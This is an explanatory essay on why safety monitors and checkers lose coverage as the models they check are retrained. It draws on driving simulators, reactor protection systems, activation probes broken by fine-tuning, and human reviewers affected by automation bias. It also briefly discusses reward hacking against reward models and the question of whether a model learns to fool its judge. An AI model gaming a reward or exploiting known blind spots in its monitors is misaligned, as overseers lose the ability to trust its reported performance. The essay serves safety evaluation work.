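A checker's coverage, the share of the checked model's failures that it catches, can fall even if nobody changes the checker. Coverage depends on which kinds of failures the model produces, and further training changes how common each kind is. If training mostly removes failures the checker was already catching, the checker misses a larger share of the failures that remain.

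Suppose a driving controller makes two kinds of dangerous mistake, and a safety monitor catches 90% of the easy kind and 10% of the hard kind. The table compares the original controller with two possible updates over the same distance.

| | Original | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy mistakes | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Hard mistakes | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Coverage | 74% | 37% | 30% |
| Accidents with the monitor | 26 | 19 | 28 |
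| Accidents predicted from the original coverage | 26 | 8 | 10 |

The last two rows use the formula

accident rate = controller's crash rate × (1 − coverage).

Update A halves the coverage, but the car still has fewer accidents. Update B makes the controller 60% safer by itself but the car less safe overall, because the ten hard mistakes it adds cause more accidents than the seventy easy ones it removes used to cause. The formula holds for both updates, as long as coverage is measured on the updated controller.

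Popov and Strigini (2010) argue in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software* that a checker's coverage, the share of a program's errors it catches, is defined only for a particular program or population of programs. A checker receives both the input and the program's output, so two programs given the same inputs can present it with different cases. In their example, a program calculates sin x to within 5%, and one of the checks rejects any output above 1. For sin 1, which is about 0.84, that check catches a version that returns 1.3 but misses one that returns 0.5. Replacing the program can therefore, in principle, move coverage anywhere between 0 and 100%.

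According to Popov and Strigini, an improvement is certain to make the whole system safer only if it fixes some failures and causes no new ones, as update A does. (The program's remaining wrong outputs must also stay the same, since a checker may catch one wrong output and miss another.)

They also warn against averaging coverage over kinds of input. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures in towns and 50% on motorways, and the car drives equally often on each. The average is 70%, but if nine in ten failures happen on motorways, the monitor catches only 54% of all failures. The average has to be weighted by how often the controller fails on each kind of input, which an update can change.

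### A driving controller at five stages of training

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in a driving simulator. Their controller was a single neural network that learned by trial and error, and they saved it at five points during training. The monitor stayed the same throughout and used no machine learning. It used simulated LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, to track objects between consecutive scans, and it braked if the car was closing in on an obstacle too fast to stop normally.

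Each version of the controller, C1 to C5, drove 2,400 scenarios, combining 150 routes, four traffic settings and four random seeds. The researchers recorded each drive without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed the same actions and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the crash, because an earlier false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard. This design let the monitor prevent crashes but not cause them, whereas sudden braking on a real road can lead to a collision from behind.

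| Default traffic | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Coverage | 76% | 76% | 69% | 72% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.228 | 0.120 | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.125 |

Between C2 and C5, the controller's own crash rate fell by 42%, but the monitor's coverage fell from 76% to 57%, and the car with its monitor was no safer. The extra training had removed only crashes that the monitor was already preventing. Those crashes, calculated as crash rate times coverage, fell from 0.38 to 0.17 per km, while the crashes the monitor missed stayed at about 0.12 per km.

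The result was worse in heavier traffic. With twice as many vehicles, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 when both ran without the monitor, but 18% more often when both ran with it. Averaged over the four traffic settings, the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 per km for C2 to 0.174 for C5. A developer who had measured the monitor's coverage with C2 and reused that figure for C5 would have predicted 0.107.

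Each coverage figure for one traffic setting is based on at most 600 crashes. That is enough to show the fall from 76% to 57% was real, but the small rise from 0.120 to 0.125 could be due to chance. Training as a whole still made the car safer, since C1 averaged 0.256 crashes per km with the monitor. Coverage also fell from C2 to C3, even though C3 was the worse controller without the monitor.

Terrosi and colleagues stress that their simulated car was immature. Even C5, without the monitor, crashed about every 3.4 km in default traffic. They say the experiment proves that the effect exists but doesn't show how common it is in real vehicles. Still, the result means a developer can't avoid long tests of the whole system by measuring coverage once, testing only the controller after each update and multiplying the two results.

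### When the checker decides what to repair

The monitor in that experiment played no part in training the controller. Terrosi and colleagues suggest studying whether using the monitor's alerts in training would reduce coverage further. Developers often use a learned specification this way, repairing the violations it reports. In the stop-sign example, repairing every reported violation leaves only failures that the detector misses, so the detector's coverage drops to zero.

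If the checker is a language model that may give a different verdict each time, coverage falls more gradually. Suppose developers start with the original controller's 100 mistakes, the checker again catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and each repair fixes only the mistake it targets. Coverage is 74% in the first round, 35% in the second and 14% in the third. About 15 mistakes then remain, nearly all of them hard. Real retraining might also fix some related mistakes that the checker missed.

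*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyses the same selection effect for answers that must pass several checks in a row. It assumes that each wrong answer has its own probability α of passing a check, so the share of wrong answers that pass k checks is the average of αᵏ. Suppose half of the answers are wrong, a check passes 30% of the wrong ones on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After ten checks, 1.8% of the accepted answers are still wrong, compared with 0.0006% if the checks were independent. If some errors always pass, extra checks never remove them. These figures are calculated, not measured, but they show why Han recommends measuring a checker on the errors of the model it will actually check.

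Reward models face a similar problem, because the language model's answers change while it trains against them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the starting model's answers becomes unreliable as those answers change. Periodically retraining it on examples reweighted to match the current model led to better summaries and chatbot answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that reward models tended to cause reward hacking when they were accurate on other models' answers but not on those of the model being trained. In reward hacking, scores rise without a matching improvement in the answers.

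This decline isn't inevitable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model against a judge for 100 steps and compared the judge's scores with an answer key for all 25,600 answers. The average score stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the model's true accuracy throughout, so the model showed no sign of having learned to fool the judge. But the run was short, and an average score can be nearly right even if the judge misses a growing share of the remaining errors.

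### Stronger models make subtler errors

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models check one another's answers and found that errors by stronger models were harder to catch. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The researchers compared the models only on problems that each had got wrong at least once. Weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious slips, whereas stronger ones tended to carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument.

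At these rates, the share of errors that the checker misses rises from 32% to 83%. Fewer errors would get past the checker only if the stronger model made less than 39% as many errors as the weaker one. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, which may explain part of the gap, but nearly all the checkers showed the same trend.

The comparison is between different models rather than successive versions of one. The stronger model can still perform better after filtering. On one group of fairly easy problems, filtering the answers with GPT-4o reduced Gemma-2-27B's lead over the smaller Gemma-2-9B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5.

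A checker's score on an old benchmark may not predict how well it checks a newer model. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested checkers on solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for olympiad problems. One checker scored 78.3 at finding the first error in solutions from an older benchmark, but 37.3 on the new ones. The new problems were also harder, so stronger models may account for only part of the drop.

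### Updates can break checkers that read activations

A probe can stop working even if the updated model makes the same mistakes as before, because fine-tuning changes the activations that the probe reads. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models for four tasks, including detecting harmful prompts and personal data, then froze the probes and retested them after twelve kinds of model update. The study covered 2,520 combinations of model, task, update, layer and training sample.

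| Update | Share of probes whose AUROC fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Quantization (storing weights less precisely) | 2% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 43% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model | 54% |

The task also affected how often probes had a drop of this size. Across all updates, 57% of the personal-data probes did, compared with 8% of those that separated unsafe prompts from similar safe ones. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests made old probes less accurate, while quantization alone had no comparable effect.

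New probes trained on the updated models recovered almost all of the lost performance, so the models' activations still contained the relevant information, but the old probes no longer read it correctly. Duan could often repair the old probes without new labels by running the same prompts through both versions of a model and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. In a further test of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. A case counted as repaired if the probe recovered at least half of the loss or its AUROC rose back above 0.70. But the tests used the same labelled prompts before and after each update, so they don't show whether the requests that an updated model wrongly answers have become harder for the probe to catch.

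*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger failure. Adding a little noise to a model's embeddings reduced a toxicity classifier to chance, yet the classifier made 72% of its errors with confidence above 80%. The paper describes the noise as turning the embedding by about one degree, but by its own formula, random noise of that size in each of 896 dimensions would turn it by about 30 degrees. Duan's real updates are therefore a better guide to how much accuracy a probe might lose, but the high confidence suggests that a broken classifier may look normal.

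### Testing the pair again after each update

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to test the controller and monitor together whenever the controller changes. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, likewise treat a monitor's results as valid only for one model in one set of operating conditions. They propose measuring how much danger the monitor removes, how much danger remains, and how much the monitor interferes with the system's normal work. The remaining danger is the best basis for comparing two versions of a model, because coverage alone would make update A look worse than the model it replaced.

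Skipping the test and waiting for problems to appear in use is risky. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that a classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until somebody supplies correct labels.

Retesting also needs more labelled inputs as the model improves. To estimate the checker's miss rate from 100 failures, a developer needs about 10,000 labelled inputs if the model fails on 1% of them, and 100,000 if it fails on 0.1%. This may be practical in a simulator, which records crashes automatically, but expert judgement takes far more time. The 200 solutions in *Hard2Verify* took over 500 hours of human work, or about two and a half hours each. At that rate, 10,000 solutions would take 25,000 hours.

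Comparing the old and new versions of a model can reduce the labeling needed to test a checker after an update. *RADE* (2026) recommends running each update on a fixed set of earlier cases and on a fresh set from changed conditions, and counting how often the system's decision changes. If a checker sees only the input and output, and always gives the same verdict on the same pair, an update can change the number of undetected failures only where the model's output changes. If the old and new versions of a classifier differ on 2% of 100,000 images, people need to label at most 2,000 images to find out whether the number of undetected failures in that sample rose or fell. To know the total number, the developer still needs a full test of the old version on the same images.

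This saves little for a chatbot, because an update changes the wording of nearly every answer. It doesn't work for probes either, because their verdicts can change even when the model's output stays the same. Duan shows that developers can predict fairly well which probes an update is likely to damage, but recommends using these predictions only to decide which probes to test first, not to replace testing.

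## Does a different sensor, a simple rule or a human give more independence than a second network?

A second network usually gets the same input as the model it checks and learns from similar examples, so the two share many errors. A developer can instead give the second network a different kind of input, replace that network with a simple written rule, or ask a person to check the model.

### Measuring a different quantity

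Engineers who build shutdown systems for nuclear reactors often have one channel measure temperature and another measure pressure. A channel is a complete path from sensor to decision, and either one can shut the reactor down. This arrangement, called functional diversity, goes further than forced diversity because the channels differ in their inputs as well as their methods. It can also help when the requirements are wrong. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) points out that separately written programs can all conform to the same wrong requirement.

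In *A note on reliability estimation of functionally diverse systems*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (1999) ask whether channels with different inputs can be assumed to fail independently. As in Littlewood and Miller's model, each channel has its own difficulty function, but in this model one function depends on pressure and the other on temperature. They accept that the two channels fail independently in any one emergency. But the joint failure rate averaged over all emergencies still includes the covariance of the two functions.

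That covariance would be zero if pressure and temperature varied independently, but the same accident usually changes both. Littlewood and colleagues think a positive covariance is quite likely, which would make the system less reliable than if its channels failed independently. They still consider functional diversity good practice, but an assessor has to measure how dependent the channels are.

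### Cameras, lasers and radar

The counterpart in driving is to check a camera with a laser sensor (LiDAR) or radar. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews the faults of each. Fog lowers the contrast of camera images and scatters laser light, so the LiDAR has a shorter range and returns fewer points. Rain, snow, and dirt on the camera's lens or the LiDAR's window also affect both sensors. Fog and darkness affect radar much less, but water or dust on its cover weakens the signal, and reflective surroundings can produce ghost objects. Vibration can misalign all three.

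Suppose 1% of obstacles appear in fog, and the sensors miss the following shares.

| | Clear weather | Fog | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.1% | 20% | 0.3% |
| Laser | 0.1% | 20% | 0.3% |
| Radar | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If the sensors fail independently within each kind of weather, the camera and laser miss the same obstacle 0.04% of the time, about 45 times as often as you would expect from multiplying their overall miss rates. The laser catches 87% of the camera's misses. Radar misses more than three times as many obstacles overall as the laser does, but it catches 99% of the camera's misses because fog doesn't affect it.

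These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Possenti and colleagues note that most studies cover a single kind of sensor or an isolated condition, and few examine several faults at once. That leaves little evidence on how often a camera and a laser miss the same obstacle.

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) ran a small experiment with toy "sensors", giving five networks pictures of the same three-dimensional handwritten digit, each from a different angle. For comparison, they trained pairs of networks on flat pictures of handwritten letters.

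| | Correlation between errors | Accuracy of one network |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, same training data | 0.71 | 91% |
| Letters, separate training data | 0.58 | 90% |
| Digits, a different view for each network | 0.24 | 70% to 82% |

Different views lowered the correlation far more than different training data did, although the digit task also differed in other ways. The errors still weren't independent. All five networks were wrong together on about 3% of the digits, whereas their individual error rates would give about 0.1% if the errors were independent, possibly because a badly written digit is hard to read from any angle. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that the results don't directly apply to cameras, lasers and radar, which differ much more than five views of one shape.

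They also calculated how a small correlation affects the number of labelled images needed. On their most favourable assumptions, showing directly that a car's perception is safe enough would take 1.5 trillion images. Using two independent systems would reduce that to 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 between them would raise it to about 37 billion.

### A channel simple enough to have no faults

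*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) identifies a case in which multiplying two probabilities is valid. The work grew out of the protection system for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The system's primary channel was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. It had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it had no faults. The secondary channel was hard-wired and much simpler, so it might plausibly have no design faults.

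Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand. Let p_B be the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. If A and B both fail, B must be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The system then fails exactly when A fails and B is imperfect.

Whether B is imperfect doesn't depend on which demand arrives. Once p_A is known, learning that B has a fault somewhere therefore doesn't change the probability that A fails on the next demand. So

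P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The same step doesn't work for two failure rates, because a failure of B suggests that the demand is hard. B's imperfection doesn't indicate how hard the demand is, since it is the same for easy and hard demands.

Suppose A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect. The bound on their joint failure rate is then one in 100,000. Out of 100 similar projects, 99 would have a perfect B and never suffer a joint failure. In the other, B might fail every time A does, on one demand in 1,000. Averaging over all 100 projects gives the bound. If B were instead known to fail on 1% of demands, the joint failure rate could be as high as one in 1,000, a hundred times the bound.

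The result holds for given values of p_A and p_B, but assessors have to estimate both, and one discovery can make them doubt both channels. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, B's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby suggest adding a separate probability C for faults common to both channels:

P(both fail) ≤ C + p_A × p_B.

With C at one in 100,000, the total in the example is about one in 50,000. If p_A and p_B were both one in 10,000, their product would be only one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000 because of C. Improving either channel further would barely lower the total unless the assessors could also justify a smaller C.

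A shared fault can defeat a simple monitor, as happened in 2005 on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fault in the computer that controlled fuel transfer kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could raise an alarm, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. They trace the problem to a mistaken idea of how to judge whether a fuel computer was working properly, which affected both the fuel computers and the warning system.

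### Why a trained network can't take the simple channel's place

A single failure during final testing disproves a claim of perfection. For a stop-sign detector known to miss 1% of signs, p_B is 1, so the bound is p_A, the same as without the detector. Retraining the detector until it passes every test doesn't help much, because later inputs may still reveal errors.

Engineers can justify a low p_B for a simple channel because they can analyse the whole design and sometimes prove that it meets its requirements. Proving that a network recognises every stop sign would require a written definition of a stop sign, which nobody has. Engineers could in principle claim that a network is perfect for a property they can write down and prove for every input, but a short conventional program could often do the same job.

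### What current designs assume

Designs for runtime assurance apply the same idea to machine learning. A simple monitor watches a learned system while it runs and overrides it when necessary. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe such a design for cars. A large network drives, and a conventional program looks for obstacles in the laser data. The program doesn't need to know what an obstacle is, only that something is there. At distance x, it is guaranteed to detect any obstacle with a height of at least

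kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. From this, the designers work out the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time.

An earlier version of the design, Perception Simplex, brakes for any critical obstacle that the network misses. Its guarantee depends on several stated assumptions:

- The monitor never fails within its specified operating conditions.
- All the sensors work correctly.
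- Every obstacle is stationary (or moving away from the car).
- Other essential parts, such as the brakes, work.

The assumption about sensors matters because the driving network also uses the laser, so a laser fault could mislead both it and the monitor.

The new version lets the monitor use the network's estimate of where the lanes are, so it needn't brake hard for an obstacle in the next lane. Because the monitor now relies on a learned output, Bansal and colleagues no longer assume that the monitor never fails. They argue that the guarantee still holds because lane detection is "independent" of obstacle detection, meaning that neither output feeds into the other. But one network computes both from the same camera and laser data, so they could easily fail together, for instance in heavy rain.

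The proof is sound because it covers only cases in which obstacle detection fails and lane detection is right. If both fail, the monitor may mistake an obstacle in the car's own lane for one in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the new version is riskier in this case, but exclude it from the guarantee. They point out that wrong lane estimates would be dangerous anyway, much like faulty brakes. However, the earlier monitor would still have braked for the obstacle. The added risk depends on how often the two outputs fail together, which the paper does not measure.

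### What a simple rule costs

The paper's simulations show why the designers wanted the lane estimates. They ran each system ten times with an obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with one nearby in the next lane, and made the driving network ignore the obstacle in every run.

| | Crashes, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 100% | 100% |
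| With the original monitor | 0% | 10% |
| With the monitor that uses lane estimates | 0% | 70% |

The original monitor prevented every crash, but it also stopped the car in nine of the ten runs in which the obstacle was harmless. In a different simulator, Bansal and colleagues had the monitor send the obstacle's location to the driving software so that the software could plan a new path. The car then completed 29 of 39 routes with an obstacle in its lane.

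Biasing a checker toward stopping the car can keep its errors different from the driving network's dangerous ones, but it causes false alarms. Bishop describes two reactor programs with faults in similar functions. One program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, and the other's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so the two never failed together. Similarly, a rule that stops the car whenever the situation is unclear mostly errs by stopping too often, whereas the driving network's dangerous errors are failures to stop.

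Simple rules also can't express many of the distinctions that led developers to use networks. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) consider an emergency brake that should stop the car for pedestrians but only slow it slightly for moving vehicles. A simple laser signal doesn't distinguish the two, so the rule would have to stop the car for everything, making it much less useful. A camera would need a network to interpret the image before it could tell them apart.

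Extra hardware and computing also cost money. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021) note in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* that running a second full perception system is not always feasible. They propose a lighter monitor that compares the objects the main system reports with laser data and checks whether their movements are plausible. It checks for errors in distance and speed, so it may not detect that the main system has mistaken a pedestrian for a lamp post. Even a fixed rule needs retesting, since the laser-based monitor in Terrosi and colleagues' simulator caught a smaller share of crashes as the controller improved.

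### Do people make different mistakes?

People's errors seem to differ from networks' errors. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues found that the error consistency between people and image classifiers was little above chance. *LAION-C* (2025) used unfamiliar kinds of distorted pictures to test models trained on huge collections of web images. The models' error consistency with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

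The newer values are higher than those from 2020, but *LAION-C* describes them as in line with results from 2021, so they show no clear rise since then. The studies used different images and models, which could hide a modest trend.

To see what these values mean for a checker, suppose a person and a network are each wrong on 10% of pictures.

| Checker | Error consistency | Share of the network's errors missed |
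|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 10% |
| Person, low end | 0.15 | 24% |
| Person, high end | 0.45 | 51% |
| Typical second ImageNet network | 0.6 | 64% |

A person would be a better checker than the second network, but far from an independent one. Some pictures are simply hard for everybody.

Independence isn't enough if the person is much less accurate than the network. *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* (2025) compared people and convolutional networks at reading values from charts. The networks' errors were more consistent with one another than with people's. But the networks were more accurate, except when the test charts differed from their training data. On charts like those in the training data, a person who overruled the network would often replace a better answer with a worse one.

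### Seeing the model's answer first

People lose much of their independence if they see the model's answer before forming their own opinion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

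Suppose a person working alone would miss 24% of a network's errors, as in the table above. If that person accepts half of the network's answers without really looking, the miss rate rises to 62%, almost the same as the second network's. Developers can avoid this by having people answer before they see the network's answer, then comparing the two, though people must then do the whole task for every case.

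Gottschalk and colleagues put the time needed to label one driving image by hand at between 5 and 90 minutes, depending on the detail required. A car approaching a stop sign has only seconds, so a person can't check its perception this way on the road. A person can, however, label recorded images to measure how often the car and its checker fail together.

### Which properties each option can check

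| Property | Different input | Simple rule | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car doesn't hit a stationary object | Laser or radar | Brake if the object is within stopping distance | Labels recordings |
| The car stops at stop signs | A map of known signs | Stop at every sign on the map | Labels recordings |
| A chatbot's answer isn't harmful | Rarely available | Block particular words or strings | Judges samples and high-stakes cases |

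Avoiding stationary objects is the best case for all three, because distance is easy to measure and the rule is easy to write. The main difficulty is limiting unnecessary stops.

For stop signs, a map gives the checker information that doesn't depend on the camera image, so a branch hiding half of a sign wouldn't affect it. But the map will miss temporary and newly installed signs, and an error in the car's estimated position could make the checker look up the wrong stretch of road. The rule is simple enough to analyse fully, but the map and the positioning system are not, so a claim of perfection couldn't cover the whole channel. Detecting signs that aren't on the map would still require a learned detector.

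Independence is hardest to get when checking a chatbot for harmful answers. The conversation is usually the only information available, so there is no different sensor to use, and a rule that blocks particular words relies on the same kind of shortcut that safety classifiers learn. The remaining option is human review. People can judge only a small share of the answers, and they should do so before they see the classifier's result.
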